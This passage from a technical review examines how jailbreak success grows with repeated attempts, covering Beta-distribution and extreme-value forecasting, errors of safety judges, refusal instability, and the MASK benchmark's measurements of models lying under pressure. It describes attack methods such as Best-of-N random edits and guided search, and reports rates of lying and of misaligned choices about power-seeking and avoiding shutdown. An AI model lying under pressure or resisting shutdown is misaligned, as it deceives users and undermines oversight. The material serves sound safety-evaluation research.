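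This happens because the requests that have not failed after N attempts are mostly those with q below about 1/N. After 100 attempts, a request with q = 10% has almost certainly failed, while one with q = 0.1% probably has not. The curve for the whole set therefore depends on how many requests have very small q. If the share of requests with q below ε is proportional to ε^a for small ε, the share that has not yet failed is proportional to N^(−a). Schaeffer and colleagues proved this. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in N requires a power law in the distribution of q near zero.

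They also asked why q should be distributed in this way. They suggested that the power law may appear because designers of test sets deliberately include items of widely varying difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to publish a neat curve than a messy one. The requests that people actually send may not follow the same pattern.

### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction. They assume that q follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to

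q^(a−1)·(1 − q)^(b−1).

The average failure rate is a/(a + b). A small a means that many requests have a q close to zero.

The curve for N attempts can be built up one attempt at a time. Requests with failure rate q survive an attempt with probability 1 − q, so among the survivors the density has one more factor of 1 − q. That makes it a Beta(a, b + 1) distribution. After j attempts the survivors follow Beta(a, b + j), and the average chance that one of them fails next is a/(a + b + j). The share S(N) that survives N attempts is therefore

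S(N) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1).

Each factor lowers the logarithm of S by about a/(a + b + j), and the sum of these amounts grows like a·ln N. So for large N,

S(N) ≈ C·N^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations, the average failure rate is 9.1%. Under the model, 73.6% of requests fail within 100 attempts and 89.4% within 1,000. If every request had the same failure rate, q = 9.1%, then 99.99% would fail within 100 attempts. A request that has withstood 100 attempts has on average a 0.4% chance of failing on the next, and one that has withstood 1,000 has a 0.04% chance. Each further halving of the number of surviving requests takes 5.7 times as many attempts per request.

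This slow curve describes someone who keeps trying to get an answer to one particular request. A developer may instead want to know whether anyone will get a harmful answer to any request. If each attempt is a new request drawn at random from the same set, the relevant rate is the average, and the probability of at least one failure within 100 attempts is again 99.99%, because even if some requests are hard, an easy one will soon be drawn. Angell and colleagues consider this second situation, with a million prompts a day that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. That gives one harmful reply a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, and their approximation treats the two figures as the same.

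### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing 159 requests 1,000 times each takes 159,000 replies, and Feng and colleagues wanted to predict the result from a tenth of that, or 100 attempts per request. The obvious method estimates each request's q as its observed share of failures and puts this into 1 − (1 − q)^N. A request with no failures in 100 attempts then gets q = 0, so the method predicts that it will never fail. A request with at least one failure gets a q of at least 1%, so the method predicts that it will almost certainly fail within 1,000 attempts. The predicted share of requests that fail within 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the share that failed within 100.

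Feng and colleagues instead choose the a and b that best explain all the failure counts together. If a request failed k times in n attempts, the model gives this count a probability proportional to

B(k + a, n − k + b)/B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). A computer finds the a and b that make the product of these probabilities over all requests as large as possible. A request with no failures then counts as evidence of a small q rather than proof that q is zero. The final step starts from the share F(n) that failed within n attempts and extends the curve:

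predicted F(N) = 1 − (1 − F(n))·(n/N)^a.

The calculation starts from a measured point, so it needs a but not b, and it partly corrects for q not being exactly Beta-distributed.

The test covered 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. For each request and combination, Feng and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts to establish the true curve up to N = 1,000, then tried to predict it from only 100 of them. For random text edits on GPT-4.1 mini, with one of the judges, the true share of requests that failed within 1,000 attempts was 93%, while the obvious method predicted 77% and the new one 89%.

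The paper gives the average error of these predictions as 1.66 percentage points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction. The 12 errors in its main table average 1.66, and 1.25 does not appear in any of its tables. The obvious method's average error was 12.04 points.

Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, two were too high and one was exact, so the method tends to understate the risk. The largest error was about six percentage points, with a prediction of 82.5% against a true figure of 88.6%. The same error is larger in relative terms for the share of requests that survived, which was 11.4% rather than the predicted 17.5%.

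Nine of the 12 combinations also passed a statistical check of the Beta assumption, two failed, and one was borderline. Feng and colleagues say these results arose because too many requests had observed failure rates near 0 or 1. Yet the predictions for the two that failed were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points, which suggests that the method can work despite some mismatch, at least when it extends the curve by a factor of ten.

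The formula can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given share of failures. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated that 95% of requests would have failed after 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three of the combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Their formula implies that the risk grows slowly when a is small, although they write that it grows quickly. If 73.6% of requests have failed within 100 attempts, the formula predicts that 95% will have failed after about 6,400 attempts when a is 0.4 and after about 800 when a is 0.8.

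When the total number of attempts is fixed, testing more requests is usually better than testing each one more often. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of *a* from about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) had already proposed a predictor based on the same distribution. It recommends making extra attempts on the hardest items, where a few attempts give the least information.

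### Rankings that reverse

An attack with a lower success rate per attempt can still succeed on more requests after many attempts. Feng and colleagues estimated from fitted distributions that, on GPT-4.1 mini, random text edits succeeded on average in about 15% of attempts, compared with about 27% for a program trained to write suffixes. By 15 attempts the random edits were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained program.

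This follows from the fitted values of a and b, which are 0.16 and 0.44 for the trained program. When both are below 1, the distribution piles up at its two ends. The program therefore succeeds nearly every time on some requests and almost never on others, so repeating it adds little. For random edits the values are 0.37 and 2.14, so there are fewer requests on which they succeed nearly every time, but also fewer on which they almost never succeed.

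The ranking of models can also change with the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when they drew few samples, but to more requests after 1,000 samples each. A model's rank by refusal rate on a single attempt is therefore weak evidence of how long it would withstand repeated attempts compared with other models.

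### Power law or exponential?

The survivors don't always decline as slowly as a power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, gave a general condition that separates slow decline from fast. Call the lowest failure rate that requests in the set come arbitrarily close to m. They assume that the share of requests near this limit follows a power law: the probability that 1 − q is at least (1 − m)(1 − ε) is about c·ε^ν for small ε. The share of requests that survives N attempts is then approximately

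c·Γ(ν + 1)·(1 − m)^N·N^(−ν).

If some requests have failure rates arbitrarily close to zero, m is zero, so the factor (1 − m)^N equals 1 and a power law remains. If even the safest requests fail at some minimum rate, m is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. The Beta model is a special case with m = 0 and ν = a, for which the general formula gives the same constant, Γ(a + b)/Γ(b).

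A small m can go unnoticed for a long time. The table below compares four invented sets of requests. The second follows the Beta model with a = 0.4 and b = 4. The third adds an independent 0.1% chance of failure to every attempt. In the fourth, a tenth of the requests can never fail and the rest follow the Beta model.

| Attempts | Same q for all (9.1%) | Beta model | Beta model with a minimum of 0.1% | Beta model with 10% of requests at q = 0 |
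|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 41.3% | 36.6% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 89.4% | 96.1% | 80.4% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 95.8% | about 100% | 86.2% |

Up to 100 attempts, the percentages in the second and third columns are so close that a test on 159 requests could not tell them apart. After 10,000 attempts, 4.2% of requests survive in one case and practically none in the other. Anyone extrapolating from a small test therefore has to assume which case applies, and that assumption matters most when the number of attempts is large.

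Halder and colleagues tested the idea by comparing plain harmful requests with the same requests under attack. Without an attack, Llama 3.2 3B had a probability very close to 1 of replying safely to most requests. Under attack, the highest probability for any request was only about 0.9, so even the safest request had a less than 1% chance of getting only safe replies in 44 attempts. The share of requests that had received only safe replies therefore fell much faster than a power law as attempts increased, but for a stronger closed model it stayed close to a power law under the same kind of attack.

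An exception that Hughes and others observed in 2024 fits this account. Under random edits, Llama 3 8B lost its refusals faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues later explained that the model complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no very resistant requests remained to slow the decline.

Halder and colleagues also modelled the change using the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. In their model, an attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls replies towards an unsafe cluster. A weak field gives a power law and a strong one gives exponential growth. The match with real language models is only qualitative, and the simple condition on m already accounts for both kinds of curve. The physical model mainly suggests why strengthening an attack would change one curve into the other.

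Any finite test set in which every request can fail will eventually follow an exponential curve, because one request has the lowest q. The power law holds until roughly the point where that request is likely to have failed. In a set of 159 requests drawn from the Beta model with a = 0.4 and b = 4, the lowest q would typically be below one in a million, so the power law would hold for roughly a million attempts or more.

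### Forecasting the worst prompt

Many people may also ask for the same forbidden information in different words. A developer who has tested perhaps 1,000 wordings then wants to know how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods from data on ordinary years.

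Their method needs the probability of a harmful reply for each wording, even when that probability is tiny. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one wording in n exceeds, so Q(1,000) is roughly the highest probability expected among 1,000 wordings. In extreme-value theory, the far tail of a broad class of distributions takes one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form for the transformed probabilities −log(−log p), which makes −log Q(n) a power law in n. They fit this power law to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n.

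For example, suppose the test gives Q(100) = 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase in n again multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 wordings and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 wordings, with one reply to each, would almost certainly have shown no harmful replies.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000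 questions, 72% were.

The other 28% of forecasts were often far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten. Even if every forecast in the accurate group was off by a full factor of ten, the rest were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, measured on the same logarithmic scale. The absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

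A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to what a developer wants to know, because it sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term that useful instructions would contain. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one question would produce a reply containing that term more than half the time. Another test placed 100,000 different sets of background instructions before multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

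The forecasts in these experiments extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this would work, but nobody can check it before deployment.

Measuring small probabilities takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues put into practice. They make a copy of the model that gives harmful replies much more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the original gives harmful replies with probability 0.0001 and the copy with probability 0.2, and each harmful reply is 2,000 times more likely under the copy. In 500 samples from the copy, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate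 is 100 × (1/2,000)/500, which is 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

The real weights vary between replies, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the copy fails in different ways from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore choose the copy that best matches the original's harmful replies. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. They also find that ordinary rewording can change a request's probability by several powers of ten, so a precise estimate for one wording may be of little use for another.

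### What the curves assume

These formulas treat attempts as independent given q. That is reasonable if every attempt uses a new random edit and a newly sampled reply. It fails if a tester samples ten replies to each of 100 edited copies. If the outcome depends mainly on the copy, those 1,000 replies provide little more information than 100 attempts. At temperature zero, repeating an unchanged prompt should add nothing. The assumption also fails if an attacker learns from each refusal, since the chance of success then rises from one attempt to the next.

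Feng and colleagues note that the fitted values of a and b are specific to a particular set of requests, model, editing method and judge. Their predictions held up when they fitted a and b to a random part of the same set. The average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points with 80 requests and to 2.9 with 40. This shows that their prediction method works with a smaller sample, but not that it works with a different kind of request. Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and deployment questions from the same source, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

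Requests that never fail would make the curve level off below 100%, as in the last column of the table of invented sets. Sampling gives every reply some probability, so q is never exactly zero for the model alone, though it may be too small to matter. A separate filter can make q zero for a certain request by blocking every harmful reply to it. No number of attempts can confirm that q is zero. If a request has withstood 1,000 attempts, one can say with 95% confidence only that q is below about 0.3%. Feng and colleagues give a version of their formula that includes a share of unbreakable requests, but they do not use it in their main tests.

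None of these experiments included a provider that limits or watches its users. Suppose each refused attempt has a chance d of getting the user permanently blocked. The probability that the user ever succeeds is then

q/(q + (1 − q)·d).

With d = 1%, a request with q = 10% still fails 92% of the time, but one with q = 0.1% fails only 9% of the time. Without blocking, unlimited attempts would make failure certain for both. Blocking therefore helps mainly with requests that take many attempts, which determine the curve at large N. It works less well if a blocked user can open another account or if many users share the attempts.

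### What random attempts cannot find

Even unlimited random sampling can find only what its distribution contains. If every attempt changes a few characters of a request, no number of attempts will place the request inside a story. A curve that levels off shows that this kind of change has stopped working, but not whether other kinds would work.

Random sampling may also miss a damaging input that lies within the distribution. If a lock opens for only one string of 20 characters from an alphabet of 30, random guessing takes about 3 × 10²⁹ attempts on average. A searcher who learns after each guess how many characters are in the right place can work out one position at a time, and needs at most 600 attempts. Random sampling does not use this information. Gradient searches on image classifiers use similar information, as do programs that rewrite a request according to the last reply. This is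 why Vega and colleagues found that 27 guided attempts achieved far more than 25 random ones.

Jones and colleagues point out two drawbacks of searching for failures instead of sampling at random. A search can miss failures if it explores the wrong kind of change or gets stuck at a poor solution, and it can find failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use. A forecast from random samples estimates how often a model will fail for users who aren't looking for failures. For users who are, it gives at best a lower limit on what they can achieve, and only if they could also have sampled at random.

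## Separating fragile behaviour from measurement error, 2025 to 2026

A judge's labelling mistakes can make a perfectly reliable refusal look fragile, because they accumulate over the thousands of replies in a large test. Suppose a model refuses a request every time, but the judge mislabels 1% of the refusals as harmful answers. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%, in 25 attempts, and almost 100% in 1,000.

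Even very rare false alarms can change the shape of the curve that plots failures against attempts. In the Beta model, adding a 0.1% chance of failure to every attempt made nearly all requests fail within 10,000 attempts. A judge that mislabels 0.1% of refusals as harmful has the same effect on the measured results, so the curve may look exponential because of the judge's errors even when the model's own failures follow a power law. Missed failures matter less when one harmful reply is enough to count a request as failed. If a judge misses a fifth of harmful replies and its errors are independent, it still flags at least one of three harmful replies 99% of the time.

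### Requiring more than one failure

To limit such false alarms, Vega and colleagues used human labels to choose their minimum numbers of compliant replies. Three of them split 1,220 sets of 25 replies among themselves and recorded whether at least one reply in each set really complied.

| Edit | Compliant replies required | False alarms if one is enough | False alarms with the threshold | Successes missed if one is enough | Successes missed with the threshold |
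|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters replaced | 3 | 19.7% | 4.9% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Characters inserted | 2 | 15.6% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Characters deleted | 2 | 17.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Random string inside the request | 3 | 12.9% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 10.2% |

A judge with independent errors would produce the 19.7% in the first row if it mislabelled only 0.9% of individual replies.

The threshold has a large effect on the results. For Llama 3.1, replacing characters raised compliance by 14.2 percentage points if one compliant reply was enough, but by only 5.3 points if three were necessary. Some bias remains even then, because the judge raises more false alarms on edited requests than on originals, where the rate was 2.4%. One can correct for this by solving

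observed rate = true rate × (1 − share missed) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

For Llama 3 with deleted characters, this correction reduces the increase from 16.4 points to about 12. The correction is rough, since the judge's error rates may differ between models.

A threshold also hides rare failures, even though an attacker needs only one. A request with q = 2% has a 40% chance of at least one real failure in 25 attempts, but only a 9% chance of two or more and a 1% chance of three or more. A threshold also doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake repeatedly, for example by mislabelling every reply in a certain style. The error rates in the table are probably also somewhat optimistic, because Vega and colleagues used the same labels to choose the thresholds and to evaluate them. Only one person labelled each set, so the labels don't show how often people would disagree.

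### Safety judges compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the replies that determine an attack's reported success. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests, and had one judge pick out the replies that seemed harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts. Four other judges labelled a selection of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%, where guessing would have given 50%.

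This does not mean that safety judges are wrong about half of all replies, because the first judge had already removed most plain refusals, which are common and easy to label. But reported success rates count only flagged replies, so errors among them matter a great deal.

The problem is worst for Best-of-N, an attack that submits up to 10,000 randomly edited copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply as harmful. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction and the lowest after. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. This is reasonable if testing stops at the first flagged reply, but it lowers the rate too much if a request has many. If a request has ten flagged replies and each independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, there is an 89%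 chance that at least one is. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports much better judging. Its three automated evaluators together agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 attempted jailbreaks. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. The team rechecked every reply on which people and evaluators disagreed, but this could not reveal mistakes that both had made.

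These results are compatible with the 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful. With the leaderboard's error rates, the evaluators would flag about 76 of them, along with 228 harmless replies, so only 25% of the flagged replies would be harmful. If half of all replies were harmful, 97% of the flagged replies would be. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to evaluate strong attacks but unsuitable for finding rare failures.

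Some judges err mainly in the other direction. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that every dense judge it tested with 7 to 9 billion parameters under-reported compliance. (A dense model uses all its parameters for each token.) On one set of replies, these judges found no compliance, while people and larger judges found a substantial amount. Such a judge may make the same error every time, so rerunning it does not reveal the problem. Counting how often it uses each label is easy and would at least suggest that something is wrong.

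Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When three of the four judges had mislabelled a reply, the fourth judge's accuracy fell to as little as 17%. *ShallowDefend* found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts and reports its results under several judges. Reporting results this way shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge, but not which judge is right.

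*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows how far bias can outweigh noise in a different task, choosing the better of two systems. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human choice in 22 after only 25 verdicts per pair. GPT-6 Luna failed to match it in 16 pairs at any sample size tested. A majority vote of five judges failed in three pairs, more than the best single judge.

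The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges two equivalent sets of instructions for comparing answers to ten questions. One judge preferred the same answer under both sets on eight questions, and the other did so on seven. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions caused more variation than there was between human annotators. A test of wording should therefore keep the judge's instructions fixed, then repeat the analysis with different ones.

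### Refusals that vary without any edit

A perturbation study has to show that editing a prompt changes a model's replies more than repeating the same prompt does. *The Instability of Safety* provides a baseline. It tested four open models on 876 plainly worded harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A seed is the number that starts a sequence of random draws. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose replies did not all receive the same label.

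| Model | Five replies at temperature 0 | Five replies at temperature 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Many of these changes are between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average share of requests with mixed labels from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting it as compliance lowers the share to 17.8%.

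The models were not deterministic at temperature zero. Llama gave exactly the same text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5 on only 17.6%. This is probably because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently when they process requests in batches, and a tiny difference can change which token ranks first. A single reply at temperature zero is therefore an imperfect control.

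The identical texts also directly test the judge, which gave mixed labels to identical replies for 1 of 643 Llama requests and 9 of 154 Qwen2.5 requests. At least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 apparent changes at temperature zero therefore came from the judge. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of those 81 changes, but only one or two of about 45 for Llama. The judge ran at temperature 1, which probably added to the noise.

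A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the models and agreed with the first on 89.1%. But the first judge labelled 2,915 replies fully compliant, compared with only 1,955 for the second. Counting only the replies on which they agreed lowered the share of requests with mixed labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the variation is therefore probably real, but nobody checked the labels by hand, and the two judges may make the same errors.

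Copyright requests account for much of the instability. Llama was unstable on 89% of the 112 copyright requests, meaning that fewer than 16 of its 20 replies to a request had the same label. It was unstable on none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A single overall rate is therefore a poor guide to stability on the most dangerous requests.

The paper recommends at least three samples per request, because the most common label among three matches the most common label among all 20 about 95% of the time. Taking three samples is a sensible way to find a model's usual behaviour, but it will usually miss rare failures. If a model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, there is only a 14% chance that three samples will include such an answer.

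Vega and colleagues ran an appropriate control at temperature 1, but their stricter counting rule for edited requests hid part of the effect. If one compliant reply counts as compliance for both edited and unedited requests, deleting characters raises Llama 3's compliance by 13.3 points instead of 4.0. For Llama 3.1, the change is −1.1 points instead of −8.7. The comparison could still be biased under this equal rule, because the judge may raise more false alarms on edited requests. Settling this would require human labels for 25 sampled replies to each unedited request.

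### When the scoring causes the variation

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. Older scoring methods compare the probabilities of the listed options or look for an answer in a fixed form, so they mark a correct answer wrong if the model gives it in another form.

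On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's measured accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model compared each answer with the correct one, the standard deviation was half a point. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language-model judge. So scoring can avoid the artefact without a language model, as long as it recognises every correct answer.

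Human labels support this conclusion for average accuracy, but less so for individual questions. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. This share was 48% on a set of very difficult science questions. Average accuracy can stay constant while individual answers change in both directions, as *Latent Undertow* found for refusals.

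Studies that detect refusals by searching for stock phrases have a similar problem. SmoothLLM's phrase list counted a confused reply as a successful attack, and a list that includes words such as "sorry" can count an apologetic but complete answer as a refusal. Hua and colleagues' remedy doesn't transfer directly, because their judge was given the correct answer, whereas a safety judge has no reference answer to use when deciding whether a reply is harmful.

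Fragility can also be real but confined to close questions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalysed another scholar's experiment in which GPT-4.1 decided five contested legal cases, each reworded 2,000 times. The verdict changed in at most 3% of rewordings in two cases and in 2% to 9% in a third. In the other two it changed in 28% to 52%, so an average over all five would describe none of them well.

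### Does the altered prompt ask for the same thing?

If an edit changes the request, a different reply may be correct. *POSIX* (2024) therefore defines prompt sensitivity only over variations that preserve the user's intent. This excludes some tiny edits, such as deleting one letter to turn "kill" into "ill", but includes complete paraphrases that keep the meaning.

Vega and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their edits small and judging every reply against the original request, so a harmless answer to a garbled request should not count as a success. The judge doesn't always apply this rule well. One of the requests that PAIR made milder originally asked for an insulting reply to a parent's post about a daughter's ballet performance. PAIR's version asked for a tactful review that avoided blatant insults, and the judge still counted the review as a success.

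Automatic similarity scores help remove bad paraphrases, but they can miss a change from "how to prevent" to "how to cause". A stronger check is to show people the altered prompt without the original, ask what it requests, and compare their answers with the original intent. People should also judge whether the same policy applies to both versions, which is doubtful for some of Heverin's rewordings.

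### A perturbation test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether typing errors make a model less likely to refuse 200 harmful requests. A sound test could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the edits, the judge and the counting rule in advance, and have people check a sample of edited requests for changes in meaning.
2. Make ten random edits of each request and draw five replies to each edit. Draw 50 replies to the unedited request at the same temperature.
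3. Mix all 20,000 replies together and have the judge label them without knowing which prompts contained edits.
4. Have people label random samples of flagged and unflagged replies from both groups.
5. Correct the two failure rates, subtract one from the other for each request, and calculate an interval for the average difference.

Sampling several replies per edit separates the edit's effect from random variation. Suppose a model fails to refuse in 5 of 50 replies to edited versions of a request. If all five failures come from one edit, that edit probably matters. If they come from five different edits, random sampling is a better explanation, and the model would probably fail about as often on the unedited request.

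Now suppose the judge flags 300 of the 10,000 replies to unedited requests and 500 of the 10,000 replies to edited ones. People check 200 flagged replies from each group and confirm 60% in the first and 70% in the second. They also check 400 unflagged replies from each group and find two harmful ones each time. The estimates are

unedited: 3% × 0.60 + 97% × 0.005 = 2.3%

edited: 5% × 0.70 + 95% × 0.005 = 4.0%

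The difference is 1.7 points, slightly less than the judge's 2. But finding two harmful replies in 400 is consistent with a true rate from 0.06% to 1.8%, so missed failures could outnumber the flagged ones in the unedited group. The developer should have people check more unflagged replies before relying on either rate.

The interval also has to allow for the fact that 10,000 replies came from only 200 requests. If two replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.3, then 50 of them carry as much information about the average rate as

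50/(1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 3.2,

independent replies. The whole group is then worth about 640 replies, and the margin of error on a rate of 4% grows from 0.4 to 1.5 points.

Comparing each request with its own control recovers some of this precision, because a fragile request tends to raise both rates. To calculate the interval, one can draw 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keep all the replies to each, and calculate the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. *The Instability of Safety* used this method, called a bootstrap over prompts, for its average stability score. A full analysis would also resample the human labels, so that the interval includes uncertainty about the judge.

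The developer may also want to report the share of requests that failed at least once. Both groups must then have the same number of attempts and the same counting rule. If a request has only one or two flagged replies, people should read them all, because a single false alarm can decide the result for that request.

### What zero failures can show

If a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate may still be close to 1%. With a rate of exactly 1%, it would pass all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. More generally, the highest rate that has at least a 5% chance of producing no failures in n trials is

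1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is an upper limit with 95% confidence, not an estimate that the true rate is 1%.

The limit applies only to what the trials sampled. Sampling 300 edits of one request, with one reply to each, gives a limit on that request's failure rate. Testing 300 randomly chosen requests once each gives a limit on the average failure rate across all such requests, some of which may fail every time. If the 300 replies come from 30 requests, and replies to the same request nearly always agree, there are effectively only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. A judge that misses 23.6% of failures also raises the limit for 300 independent trials from 1% to 1.3%.

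No such limit covers the worst case. There are about 200 trillion ways to replace four characters in a 90-character request with letters, digits and symbols from an ordinary keyboard. At temperature zero, a failure rate of 1% would mean that two trillion of these altered requests get a harmful answer. If only one did, 300 random trials would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker with a good search method might find it.

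## Honesty under small changes of input, 2025 to 2026

Scoring a model's honesty requires knowing what the model represents as true, whereas scoring a refusal requires only the request and the reply. Rewording the input can affect an answer's correctness (whether it matches the facts), its consistency (whether it matches the model's other answers) and its honesty (whether it matches what the model represents as true).

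Suppose a model gives 1665 as the year of the Great Fire of London whenever someone asks neutrally. The fire was in 1666, so the model is consistent and honest but wrong. A user then says a guidebook has gone to print with the year 1667 and asks for a sentence confirming it. If the model confirms 1667 for ten different wordings of this request, its ten answers agree but contradict its belief that the year was 1665. If a typo in the neutral question makes the model answer 1666, that answer is correct but doesn't match its other answers to the neutral question.

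A tester also can't measure the model's belief once and then treat it as fixed. The typo may have changed what the model represents as true or how it reads the question, and in either case the new answer could be honest. A fair test has to estimate the belief again under the same change of wording.

### How researchers estimate belief

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it the same thing several times, when it has no reason to lie, and to accept the answer only if the replies agree. This works on any model, but it favours stable beliefs, because discarding inconsistent answers removes the cases in which a small change matters most.

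The other method uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Researchers run true and false statements through the model, record the activations at a chosen token and layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They usually evaluate the probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because the labels mark whether each statement is actually true, the probe measures the model's beliefs only to the extent that those beliefs are correct.

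### MASK: lies under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used repeated questioning to separate honesty from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some goal, for example writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide.

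The test has three stages:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt. In a separate conversation it answers three neutral questions about the proposition, plus two indirect ones if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer.
2. A judge model works out which answer to the proposition each reply implies.
3. A program compares the answers. A lie is a clear answer under pressure that contradicts a consistent belief. Evasive replies, and cases without a consistent belief, do not count as lies.

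In most examples the model must already know the fact. In one of the six categories, the prompt supplies the facts and encourages the model to misreport them, so that category has no belief questions.

Ren and colleagues also ran the pressure prompts ten times each on most models and counted an example as a lie if any of the ten replies was a lie. The fourth column below shows the share of examples that would be counted as lies over ten independent runs if every example had the same failure rate.

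| Model | Lies in one run | Lies at least once in ten runs | Ten runs, if all examples were alike | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 46.7% | 93% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 95% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 99.7% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 67.4% | over 99.9% | 71.6% |
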